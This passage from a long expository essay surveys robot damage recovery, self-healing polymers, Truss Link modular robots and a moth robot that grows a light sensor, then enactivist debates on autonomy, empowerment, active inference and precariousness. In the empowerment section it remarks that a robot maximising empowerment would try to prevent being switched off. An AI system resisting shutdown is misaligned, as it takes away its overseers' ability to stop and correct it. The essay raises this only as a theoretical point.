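| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With one leg shortened, the robot walked as fast as an intact robot using the standard gait. This comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the map also contained faster gaits for the intact robot. Compared with those gaits, the robot lost a quarter of its speed with a shortened leg and nearly half with two legs missing.

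The same method worked for 14 kinds of joint damage in a robotic arm, usually within 30 seconds. It requires the map to contain at least one gait that the damaged body can still perform, and it relies on a measure of success that the designers chose.

### Self-models in 2025 and 2026

Bongard's robot made special movements to test its models, which is risky for a robot that is already damaged. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids this by letting the robot keep walking with its usual gait. A motion sensor records how the body moves, and a program compares the recording with simulations in which various legs are missing or faulty.

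*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) showed that a robot could learn its three-dimensional shape, and how that shape moves, from ordinary two-dimensional video. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) found that blurred or noisy images made such robots worse at predicting their shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images while preserving the robot's outline restored performance almost to normal.

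*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest of the recent results, in a soft robotic wrist. The wrist moves by twisting plastic lattice tubes, which lengthen or shorten as they turn. It estimates the forces acting on it from how the tubes have deformed, and a cut or a burn makes those estimates wrong.

A lattice has a limited number of places to break. Avtges and colleagues counted 54 ways of damaging a single tube, and assumed that a tube with more than three of them would be useless. That still leaves 26,290 possible states, counting the undamaged one, which is far too many to test. They trained a neural network on a sample of damaged tubes and used it to produce a small set of force predictions, F₁ to F_K, each for a different representative kind of damage. After new damage, the program mixes these predictions:

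F = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a_K F_K

It picks the weights a₁ to a_K that best fit a few seconds of measurements. If one prediction is 6 newtons, another is 10 and the true force is 8, equal weights on those two would fit. The whole process takes less than a minute because the neural network doesn't change.

Letting the program adapt cut the error in the robot wrist's force predictions by 90 per cent. In a test where the wrist had to trace a contour by feel, it recovered as much as 100 per cent of its original performance after people melted its tubes, cut them with scissors or mended them with glue. However, the program must be given the true force while it adapts, either from a separate sensor or from a known weight that the robot has picked up.

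Few working robots repair or rebuild any part of their own bodies. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, report that engineers usually train a humanoid's control system in advance and then freeze it, although the robot's joints wear and its sensors drift for years afterwards. They list the body among the things a robot should be able to update, but much of what they mean is calibration and changes to the robot's self-models, which adjust the software to a worn joint without repairing the joint.

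### Materials that heal

Self-healing robots contain polymers whose reversible bonds rejoin severed material (Pankratov, Zinatullin and colleagues, 2026, *Receptogenesis in a Vascularized Robotic Embodiment*). This healing restores the body only to its previous state.

One well-known type of self-healing polymer relies on the Diels–Alder reaction, in which a furan group and a maleimide group join to form a ring. These rings tie the polymer's chains into a network. Heating the polymer opens many of the rings, which lets the chains move and make contact across a cut. As the polymer cools, new rings form between the two sides. Ordinary rubber cannot do this because the links that hold it together do not re-form after they break.

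In 2017, engineers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel made a soft gripper, a soft hand and artificial muscles out of Diels–Alder polymers. All three were powered by air pressure, so a puncture would disable them. Mild heating completely closed realistic cuts and holes, left no weak spot at the scar, and restored nearly all of their original performance.

Heat triggers the repair, but the polymer does not produce that heat. A robot with a heater and a damage sensor could start the repair itself, but it would then depend on parts that the polymer cannot mend. The two sides of the cut must also be touching, so heating could not fill the hole left by a piece torn out of the gripper. Skin can fill a gap because its cells use energy and material from food to divide and make new tissue.

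### Truss Links

A damaged part that can't heal usually has to be replaced. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built robots that can replace damaged parts with modules they find nearby.

Each module, called a Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. It contains two motors, a small computer, a radio and batteries. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely inside its holder, so links can join at almost any angle. A link detaches by contracting fully and pulling the ball back inside its casing.

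A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

According to Wyder and colleagues, the extra link made the robot over 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope. The gain comes from quicker steps, since each step was actually shorter:

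| | Distance per step | Time per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 6.6 cm | 36 s | 10.9 cm a minute |
| Tetrahedron with added link | 4.8 cm | 16 s | 18.2 cm a minute |

The robot with the stick was also much less consistent, because it tended to turn sideways. The averages leave out stretches where a robot got stuck.

Another experiment tested link replacement. Each link is programmed to contract and detach when its battery runs too low. The tetrahedron first attached itself to a spare link. The old walking stick then shut down, dropped off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position and picked up the spare about two and a half minutes after losing the old link. By about six minutes after the loss, it was walking with the new one.

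Wyder and colleagues also let robots of three shapes crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge, and each shape re-formed at least once after the fall separated its magnetic joints. Several other attempts failed, some because links had rolled out of reach.

In all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, directly or by starting prepared sequences of movements. Even so, folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was hard. Over 37 attempts, the operator practised and the team adjusted the surroundings. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

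To find out what might happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated six links moving at random in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but the tetrahedron never formed. They argue that the tetrahedron would have appeared with more runs, and conclude that the links could "grow" even if they acted randomly. With no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about one in 670 per run, and could be far lower. The operator's success shows that the fold is physically possible, but this is only weak evidence that random commands would produce it in a reasonable time.

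### A moth that makes a sensor

A Truss Link robot can use only the kinds of part that someone has already made, whereas the moth-shaped robot developed by Pankratov and colleagues at the University of Tartu and the Italian Institute of Technology produces a part that did not exist before. *Robot moth grows new sensor using its own blood* (Kardoudi, 2026) is one of the reports on it from November 2026.

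The moth's body is 3D-printed from clear plastic. Veins about a millimetre wide run through it, and gaps between the printed lines form a network of much finer channels. The whole system holds about 3 millilitres. The fluid for making a sensor is mostly pyrrole, a small organic molecule, and a chemical that starts a reaction when light hits it. Within about 20 seconds, the mixture soaks roughly a hundredth of a millimetre into the plastic.

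Ultraviolet light then links the pyrrole molecules into polypyrrole, a black polymer that can conduct electricity. This takes about a minute and happens only where the light falls, with a precision of 0.3 millimetres. When ultraviolet light hits the patch again, the patch's electrical resistance drops temporarily. A small computer on the robot detects the change and flashes a lamp or makes the wings flap. The same light had no effect before the patch formed.

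The sensor becomes more sensitive with repeated exposure because pyrrole left in the plastic continues to react. Resistance varied tenfold between sensors, which would be a serious fault in factory-made ones. Pankratov and colleagues dealt with this by programming the computer to respond to changes in resistance, and they regard the variation as a record of the conditions in which each sensor formed. The sensors still worked after more than four months in storage.

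The researchers supplied almost everything else. They distilled the pyrrole, mixed the fluid, chose when to load it, and provided the ultraviolet lamp and the mask that set where the sensor would form. They also paused the printing of the body to press in pairs of gold wires by hand, which the patches needed to send a signal. The wings ran on an external power supply. The pump runs without feedback, as Vazquez (2026) notes in *Robots con sistema circulatorio*, so the robot does not regulate its own circulation.

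For a robot outdoors, sunlight might replace the lamp and shadows might replace the mask. Pankratov and colleagues envision this sort of use, in which the surroundings determine where a sensor appears. They also suggest that a robot might carry the chemicals in a reservoir or harvest them. So far they have demonstrated a single reaction with a known result, which they say is not "a true evolutionary or multi-outcome adaptive system".

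### Are "metabolism" and "growth" the right words?

Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for robot metabolism. The robot must grow without physical help, except from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts. Their experiments arguably meet both conditions. However, neither condition requires the robot to control its own movements, so its growth would count as robot metabolism even if a person decided every movement.

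The definition of metabolism applied to Truss Link robots also requires less than Boden's third sense, the one biologists use, which requires connected chemical processes. A Truss Link robot doesn't change the links it takes in, including the charge in their batteries.

Wyder and colleagues compare their modules, called Truss Links, to amino acids, the 20 or so units from which living things build proteins. Humans cannot make nine of those amino acids and have to get them from food, so a system can use ready-made units and still have a metabolism. But Truss Links only attach and detach, while the body breaks amino acids down for energy, converts some into others, and joins them into thousands of proteins with different functions, including the ones that digest food.

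"Growth" is easier to defend if it means getting bigger by adding units, as a crystal does. The moth's body, by contrast, stays the same size while a chemical reaction inside it turns raw material into a working part, which is closer to how an animal develops an organ. Kardoudi's headline fairly describes the moth as growing a sensor, but "its own blood" is a less fair description of the fluid, because an animal makes its blood.

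### Do the repairs reach the repair machinery?

A body can keep working indefinitely only if it can also repair the parts that do the repairing. Cells can do this. Ribosomes, which assemble a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so a cell can use old ribosomes to make the protein parts of new ones. A machine that can repair everything except its repair system will last only until that system fails.

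| Machine | What it restores or adds | What does the work | Can the machine renew that as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard's and Cully's walking robots | A way of moving | Computer, sensors and motors | No |
| Brussels gripper | Cut polymer | Reversible bonds and outside heat | The bonds, but not the heat source |
| Truss Link robot | A whole module | Other modules and an operator | The modules, but not the operator's controls |
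| Robot moth | A light sensor | Pump, fluid and outside lamp | No |

The robotic moth has the most lifelike chemistry, but it fails the test completely. Its new sensor can make the wings flap but does not help pump the fluid, make the pyrrole or produce the next sensor. If the pump broke, the robot could not build another from polypyrrole.

Of the machines covered here, Truss Links come closest to rebuilding their own bodies. A link that a robot picks up has the same motors and magnets as the links already in its body, so it could help with the next replacement. In principle, a tetrahedron could do the physical work of replacing its own links one at a time until none of the originals remained. Wyder and colleagues have demonstrated only the easiest step, replacing a link used as a walking stick, which the tetrahedron can stand up without. Removing one of the six links in its frame would leave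 the tetrahedron floppy just when it needed to lift the new one.

The robots can also renew themselves only by replacing whole links. A robot can discard a link with a dead battery, but it cannot change the battery, and people build each link from over $200 worth of parts. Wyder and colleagues accept that a self-sustaining population of these robots would need "a continued supply of robot material". Without that supply, the robots could take links from each other, but the total number of working links would fall as links wore out.

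## Can engineers build a system that produces itself?

A Truss Link robot, unlike a cell, cannot make its own parts. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds and simulates lifelike systems, have long called their machines autonomous, but most meant something less demanding than self-production.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Froese and colleagues found three main uses of the word "autonomous" that concern only behaviour. Engineers often call a robot autonomous if it works without human help, and some have extended the term to remotely controlled Mars explorers. Other researchers require the robot to pursue goals, though one version of this requirement includes thermostats. Others require stable and flexible behaviour, which is easier to measure. For example, a robot that is back on course two seconds after a push is more stable than one that takes ten.

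A robot can meet any of these definitions regardless of who built it or what holds it together. An ordinary robot is not autonomous at all by the standard of constitutive autonomy, or self-production, because its existence as a single thing does not depend on what it does.

Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) plot behavioural and constitutive autonomy on separate axes in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. A Mars rover would score well on the behavioural axis but stay at the bottom of the constitutive one. In an organism the two depend on each other, because it can act only while its internal processes keep it intact, and those processes can continue only if its actions secure suitable surroundings.

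Froese and colleagues concluded in 2007 that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour over the previous decade or so, but that few researchers were working on constitutive autonomy. Many instead assume that their agents have it. In an approach developed by Randall Beer, the modeller assumes that the agent is alive, specifies which conditions would kill it, and studies how it avoids them. Froese and colleagues describe such an agent as constitutively autonomous "by definition only".

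### Why sensing and acting are not enough

A robot's movements change what its sensors register, which changes how it moves next. This closed loop lets the robot respond to the world without relying on a stored description that goes out of date. Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that the loop does not make the robot's internal signals meaningful, contrary to what some roboticists concluded.

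Some simpler machines have the same kind of feedback loop, such as a thermostat or a torpedo that steers towards a ship. Hans Jonas asked whether such a torpedo is a whole that could have a purpose, and decided that sensing and movement alone do not make it one. It would also need some concern of its own that connects what it senses to what it does.

A designer might try to add this concern by giving a robot two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst, an example Froese and Ziemke discuss. The inputs affect the robot's behaviour, but they only make the path from sensors to motors more complicated. The robot would behave the same if the designer relabelled them A and B.

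Jonas located the difference in how organisms exist. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself and ceases to exist as an organism if it stops for good, whereas a robot switched off for a month is still the same robot. Froese and Ziemke call the robot's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". They conclude that events can matter only to a system that exists by doing.

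That last step is the most open to doubt. Froese and Ziemke concede that it does not follow by strict logic and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. Someone who doubts that anything matters to a bacterium could accept everything they say about its organisation and still reject their conclusion.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart offer a rival view that separates cognition from self-production. They imagine a robot that must keep moving around on a table without falling off, and they count it as cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it within these limits. Froese and Ziemke respond by adding an arbitrary rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although nothing about the robot itself had changed. The rule against falling is less arbitrary, because a fall might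 break the robot, but the robot does not need to keep moving to exist.

### Two principles and the machines that come closest

Froese and Ziemke turn this argument into two design principles. The principle of constitutive autonomy requires a system to generate its own identity at some level of description. The principle of adaptivity requires it to actively regulate how it senses and acts in relation to some limit on its viability. They consider both necessary for a system to have a meaningful perspective on the world, but do not claim that together they are sufficient.

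Engineers can satisfy a weak form of adaptivity by choosing for themselves the limits a system must stay within. Di Paolo set limits on neural activity in his robots, which recovered after their light sensors were swapped. Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey evolved a simulated agent whose food was in a warm place in some environments and a cold place in others. The agent learned where to look, and learned again when conditions changed, although the weights in its network were fixed. One slow neuron seems to have stored which environment the agent was in. Froese and Ziemke regard such work as a useful way to study adaptivity, but the limits still come from outside the agent.

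Froese and Ziemke also consider EcoBot-II, and imagine a version that could gather all its own food. They judge that even this robot would not produce itself. But foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power the foraging, so they suggest that the cycle as a whole might be autonomous even though the robot was not. They admit that nobody knew how to test this, because there was no agreed method for finding a self-producing unit in a pattern of behaviour.

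The examples that do best on constitutive autonomy are simulated cells. Bourgine and Stewart's model has a spherical membrane made of component C, surrounded by a supply of component A, which can pass through it. Three reactions keep it going:

A + A → B, on the inner surface of the membrane

C → D, which leaves a hole in the membrane

B → C, when a B inside the cell meets a hole

The membrane makes the first reaction possible and keeps B from escaping, and B repairs the membrane. If a hole gets too big, B may leak out before it can attach. Froese and Ziemke judge that this model satisfies constitutive autonomy but has no adaptivity and hardly interacts with its surroundings. They compare it with *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that gets what it needs from a nearly constant environment.

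Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki made a simulated cell that moves. They took the grid model that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974 and allowed pieces of the membrane to be inserted, removed and shifted. When one side has more raw material, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the opposite side, and the cell drifts towards the richer area, although nobody programmed it to look for food. Froese and Ziemke consider this a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own. However, the cell cannot adjust how it moves, whereas *E. coli* has separate machinery for steering. They suggest letting the cell control the rate at which it loses membrane pieces, since rounder cells follow the food faster.

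| Example | Produces itself | Senses and acts | Regulates how it does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoises | No | Yes | No |
| Di Paolo's robots | No | Yes | Yes, within limits he chose |
| EcoBot-II | No | Yes | No |
| Bourgine and Stewart's cell | Yes, in simulation | Barely | No |
| Ikegami and Suzuki's cell | Yes, in simulation | Yes | No |

When Froese and Ziemke wrote, nobody had made an artificial system that fully satisfied both principles. Researchers also disagree about whether a simulated cell can produce itself or only represent a cell that does. This doubt doesn't apply to the simple cells that chemists try to make in the laboratory, because their membranes are physical.

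### Designing something that designs itself

Constitutive autonomy poses a problem for engineers because, if they specify a machine's parts, its boundary and how everything fits together, they also determine its identity. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll contrasted a watch, whose maker produces the parts and then assembles them, with a newt, which grows its organs from a single cell.

Artificial evolution does not remove the problem, because an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to score and copy, so someone has to decide what counts as an individual before the first generation. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. They propose that engineers design an environment in which an agent can form, and that this agent then produce the desired behaviour. They describe this as engineering "second-order emergence", because the engineers are two steps away from the behaviour.

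Froese and Ziemke say that the designer should have no direct influence on the agent. That seems too strict. If a chemist assembled an exact copy of a living bacterium, molecule by molecule, the copy would make its own enzymes and membrane just as the original does. They themselves note that autopoiesis depends on what kind of system something is, whatever its origin. An engineer could therefore specify a system completely at the start, as long as it then maintained itself. The practical difficulty is finding parts that can make one another, which few of the parts engineers normally use can do.

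Success would also make machines more robust, because a self-producing machine would maintain the mechanism that regulates it.

### Keeping options open

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose that one quantity could help machines meet both principles. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into its own future sensor readings. It is high when the agent has several actions available and can detect the difference between their effects:

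E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is the agent's action and S is its next sensor reading. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, measured in bits, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and its sensor registers only light or dark. On an open floor, turning left always gives light and turning right always gives dark. If the robot chooses each half the time, the reading is as uncertain as a coin toss, but anyone who knows the action can predict it. On a slippery floor, the robot ends up facing the wrong way one time in ten. If the robot is stuck in a dark corner, the sensor reads dark whichever action it chooses.

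| Situation | Uncertainty about the reading | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Slippery floor | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Stuck in a dark corner | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment would stay out of the corner, even if it had no plans to use the freedom it kept. Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge in high wind. It does better to keep to the middle, because at the edge the wind is more likely to blow it off and leave it unable to act. Such an agent can therefore respond to a growing danger before it is harmed, which is a large part of adaptivity.

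Their case for constitutive autonomy is less convincing. They argue that an agent with no empowerment cannot maintain itself and will eventually fall apart. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also preserves its ability to keep doing so. They see this circularity as the kind of closure that defines a self-producing system.

However, they acknowledge that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious, and they assume that the agent already has a boundary. Self-production is supposed to explain both the precariousness and the boundary. A system can also have empowerment without self-production, or the reverse. The robot on the open floor has a full bit of empowerment but makes none of its parts. Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell makes its own membrane but has almost no actions to choose from, so its empowerment is close to zero.

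Guckelsberger and Salge also treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, because the agent cannot recover without help. By this definition, switching off a robot kills it even if every part is intact, and a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to prevent being switched off. Empowerment may be a good guide to action for a system that already has to maintain itself, but it does not turn a robot into such a system.

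### Staying in expected states

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, start from Karl Friston's free energy principle. Any organism has to stay within a limited range of states. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. In Friston's technical sense, a sensory state is surprising if it is improbable for that organism:

surprise = −log p(sensory state)

An organism cannot calculate this surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, a quantity that is never less than the surprise, so keeping free energy low also limits surprise. The organism can keep free energy low by revising its internal model of the world or by acting to bring about the states it expects. Acting for this purpose is called active inference.

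The principle applies very widely. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam and fall into step can be described as inferring each other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and distinguish it from the adaptive kind, in which an agent compares possible courses of action by their expected free energy. In simplified form:

expected free energy = −(instrumental value + epistemic value)

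Instrumental value is how well the results of an action would match the agent's preferences, and epistemic value is how much the agent would learn from it. Suppose a simulated bacterium assigns running forward an instrumental value of 3 and an epistemic value of 1, and assigns tumbling to a new heading an instrumental value of 1 and an epistemic value of 2. Running has the higher total, 4 against 3, and so the lower expected free energy. If the bacterium then heads away from food and the instrumental value of running falls to 0, tumbling becomes the better choice.

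Alexander Tschantz and others built a simulated bacterium that works on this principle and showed at least some movement towards food. Kiverstein and colleagues think the bacterium shows adaptivity, because it uses changes in free energy as a measure of how well it is doing and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

One proposal represents autonomy by giving each process in a network its own Markov blanket, a kind of statistical boundary. If you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Process A supports process B if A's activity keeps B in the states that B needs. If every process both gave and received such support, the network would be operationally closed. The proposal is an informal argument that leaves the mathematical models to future work.

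Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path*, had already criticised earlier attempts to connect the two theories, including one by Kiverstein. They object that a Markov blanket describes which variables are statistically independent, while operational closure describes which processes sustain one another. They also deny that holding together over time amounts to autopoiesis. A crystal organises itself and lasts, but it does not continually regenerate the processes that formed it. Similarly, the blanket in Friston's models is assumed, and the system does not have to produce it.

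Their other main objection is that Friston's mathematics doesn't account for how an organism's past can change what it is able to do, as when an infant who could only crawl learns to walk. The mathematics describes a system that has settled into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes. Such a system's past eventually stops affecting it.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps switching between exploring and pursuing its goals doesn't have to settle into one fixed pattern, and that its behaviour will depend on its past. They add that the equations are idealisations, so a real system can depart from them for a while and still fit them in the long run.

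This is a reasonable answer to the objection about history, though they have yet to build the models that would support it. It does not help with the objection about the crystal, because if the equations fit anything that stays within a certain range of states, a good fit cannot show that the system produces itself. Kiverstein and colleagues also concede that Tschantz's bacterium exists only in a computer and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, so it may model autonomy without being autonomous. So far, active inference offers an account of how an agent might choose its actions.

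### Habits that keep themselves going

Perhaps a robot could have self-sustaining behaviour without a self-producing body. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that engineers build robots that acquire habits. Kiverstein and colleagues give smoking and drinking coffee in the morning as examples of habits. Such a habit depends on processes in the brain, muscles and surroundings, and how those processes are organised depends on the person repeating the habit. A habit can sustain itself this way even if it harms the body.

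Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran modelled this idea in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). Their simulated robot has a memory made of many records. Each record stores a combined state of the sensors and motors, how that state was changing at the time, and a weight. When the robot comes close to a recorded state, the record helps make the motors change as they did before. Each weight declines steadily but increases when the robot returns to the recorded state.

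Suppose a weight falls by 1 every second and rises by 10 for each second the robot spends near the recorded state. A robot that circles a lamp every 20 seconds must spend 2 seconds of each lap near that state to keep the weight constant. If it stops circling, the weight declines.

Under some conditions, the robot developed self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, and different surroundings led to different habits. The patterns depended on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its memory, because they continued only if the robot kept encountering the right sensory states.

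Unlike Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has to repeat a habit to preserve the weights that make it more likely to repeat that habit. Neither empowerment nor active inference guarantees this kind of feedback loop.

However, the habit does not produce the robot. If every habit disappeared, the simulated body, the memory and the rule for updating weights would remain. A defender could answer that a cell does not make its atoms or the laws of chemistry, so a habit need not make the medium it exists in. This reply is fair if the habit itself is the autonomous system, in which case a turn that breaks the circle around the lamp would be bad for the habit of circling.

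It is harder to say that the turn would be bad for the robot. Smoking can be bad for a smoker because it can damage the smoker's body. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has nothing that a habit can damage in that way, so it could lose only its habits.

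## Is a robot whose battery can run flat precarious?

Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot can lose only its habits, but a real robot can run out of power. Enactivists call a process precarious if it would stop without the rest of the system to sustain it. A flat battery stops every motor and sensor, so the robot seems precarious.

Hans Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines gives a reason to doubt that such a robot is precarious. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, whereas a machine stays the same when switched off. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom". An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it is free in the sense that it is not tied to the particular atoms it contains, but it needs a steady supply of new ones. A machine keeps the same matter, so it has neither this freedom nor this need.

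Jonas applied the idea to movement too. As Di Paolo explains in a review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, an animal has to cross the distance between itself and what it needs, which it can do because its metabolism stores energy for the journey. Jonas doubted that animals had gained anything overall, since their greater freedom also made them more precarious.

A battery bridges the same kind of gap. The Johns Hopkins Beast crossed a corridor on stored charge to reach a socket, and it could fail on the way, but its body did not need rebuilding. Jonas thought that a goal-seeking machine gets its purposes from outside, and that pursuing them does nothing to make the machine what it is.

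Di Paolo brought this argument into robotics in *Organismically-inspired robotics* (2003), where he also proposed robots that acquire habits. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), he returned to his light-seeking robots with swapped sensors and asked whether a habit could be an autonomous identity in addition to the organism that has it.

### What keeps the Beast going?

*Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2008) gave a more exact test for precariousness. A process in a system is precarious if it would tend to run down when the organisation around it was removed and the physical situation otherwise stayed the same.

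Taken literally, this test seems to let the Beast in, because its driving and its charging would each stop without the other.

Di Paolo illustrates what is missing with Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple cells that Varela and colleagues used as an example in *The Embodied Mind*. Patterns of activity in the ring can sustain themselves, so they may count as operationally closed. But the rules that update the cells work equally well whatever pattern is present. If those rules are part of the system, then the system includes processes that the pattern does nothing to sustain.

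The Beast's wiring and gears correspond to Bittorio's rules. Driving and charging keep each other going, but neither maintains the machinery they both depend on. In a bacterium, metabolism produces the enzymes that drive it. Di Paolo says such a system "produces its own preconditions".

Some researchers apply the word "precarious" more broadly. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* describes a simulated pattern that repairs itself after damage. Its cells keep making small changes even when the pattern is intact, and it recovers less well if the experimenters suppress them. The paper presents this as an analogue of precariousness. By Di Paolo's standard, the analogy is only partial, because the rule that produces the changes would survive if the pattern collapsed.

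His standard also makes precariousness hard to add to a robot as an extra feature. An engineer could install a timer that disables the motors unless the robot keeps resetting it. The timer would imitate decay, but it would be one more durable part. Di Paolo, who describes life as "constantly buying time for itself", argues that the material of a living thing itself tends to break down, and that the organism has to work against the tendencies of its own components.

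### A glider in the Game of Life

"Precarious" can cover several kinds of weakness, and a machine may have one without the others. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. These differ in which aspects of a system are fixed from the outset and which exist only as long as something maintains them. Their example is a glider in John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares.

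Each square is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells, which the letters mark here:

```
         Now         One step later
Row 1    . A .       . . .
Row 2    . . B       F . B
Row 3    C D E       . D E
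Row 4    . . .       . G .
```

A and C have one live neighbour each, so they die. B, D and E have two or three and survive. The square at F has three live neighbours (A, C and D), and so does the square at G (C, D and E), so both come alive. After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one square further down and one to the right.

The grid and its rules are fixed, but nobody has to draw a glider. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) notes that gliders arise naturally from small random scatters of live cells.

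A glider can also fall apart. If someone turns off cell A before the first step, the other four cells turn into a ring of six within three steps, and the ring never changes. Without cell D, the grid is empty after two steps. In both cases the glider is destroyed while the grid remains, which is systemic fragility. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul explain in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* that a system can be fragile in this way only if its identity emerges from an underlying material into which it can decay.

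Processual fragility concerns the events inside the system, and it fits Di Paolo's earlier test. The birth at F needs A, C and D, and F then affects what happens around it at the next step. Beer and colleagues mapped these dependencies for a glider in contact with its surroundings and found 352 processes joined by 5,912 links. Thirty-two of these processes involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves, and they do not help to sustain any others.

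Something is thermodynamically fragile if it needs a flow of energy or matter to stay away from equilibrium, the state in which nothing further happens by itself. The glider is only a loose example, because the grid has no energy that could run out. A live cell on its own dies at the next step, much as an unstable substance breaks down, but four live cells in a square last forever without any input.

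Beer and colleagues used their map to work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They considered every arrangement of a patch of 78 squares, large enough to hold a glider and two layers of its surroundings. The glider lasts beyond the next step in only about one in 786 of the arrangements that have a glider in the middle.

These limits follow from the rules and from how the glider holds together, so Beer and colleagues call them intrinsic. The 45-degree limit on the homeostat's needles was extrinsic, because Ashby set it. The glider also has no fixed list of essential variables. The squares its survival depends on change from step to step, and some are outside it. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* suggests that models this simple could help biologists think about the limits that living cells generate for themselves.

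### A robot, a flame and a bacterium

The three kinds of fragility separate the robot from two things that also run out of fuel:

| | Systemic | Processual | Thermodynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a flat battery | No, it is still in one piece | Its activities have stopped, but its parts remain | It needs energy to act, but not to hold together |
| Candle flame | Yes, it disappears and leaves wax and air | Yes, heat and burning sustain each other | Yes |
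| Starved bacterium | Yes, it breaks down into loose molecules | Yes, metabolism and membrane sustain each other | Yes |

A bacterium that runs out of energy can no longer control what crosses its membrane or replace damaged proteins. If this goes on long enough, the cell falls apart, and adding sugar will not bring it back. A robot's frame and circuits don't need power to stay as they are, so a flat battery leaves almost everything in place and recharging it restores the robot.

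The argument that a battery is not enough to make a robot precarious needs a small qualification, because a lithium battery left flat for months may never hold a full charge again. But a person can replace the battery, and the damage does not spread to the rest of the robot as it does in a cell whose metabolism is failing.

Grouping the flame with the bacterium is awkward, since nobody thinks a candle has a mind. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) explains both how they are alike and how they differ. Some things, such as atoms, stay stable in isolation because breaking them up takes energy from outside, but a flame cannot survive in isolation. It lasts because it keeps itself above the temperature at which wax vapour burns, vaporises more wax, and sets up a current of air that brings oxygen and removes waste. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining.

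A candle flame can't change what it does when the wax runs low, but a bacterium can switch from swimming to tumbling when swimming no longer takes it towards sugar. Bickhard calls the bacterium's switching recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself.

The Beast could switch between activities, which a flame cannot do. It roamed when its battery was charged and looked for a socket when its battery was low. But little depended on which activity it chose, because its metal frame was stable in the way an atom is and would have stayed in one piece either way.

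One objection is that a candle can be relit as easily as a robot can be recharged, so the possibility of a restart doesn't set the robot apart. If a relit flame is a new flame, we could also say that a recharged robot starts a new run, and that the old run ended when the battery ran flat. A run is then as fragile as a flame, but much less of what we care about depends on its survival, because the body, the program and any stored memories carry over to the next run.

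Being like a flame is not enough for a life-based theory of mind either. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reviews Nathaniel Virgo's argument that simple structures maintained by a flow of energy are useful models of life because they share many properties of organisms. *Pregnant Agencies* replies, in effect, that decay is one of the shared properties, since everything far from equilibrium tends to run down. It argues that organisms are precarious because they have to produce themselves from their surroundings while staying distinct from those surroundings, and too much of either would destroy the other.

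### Organisms that stop and start again

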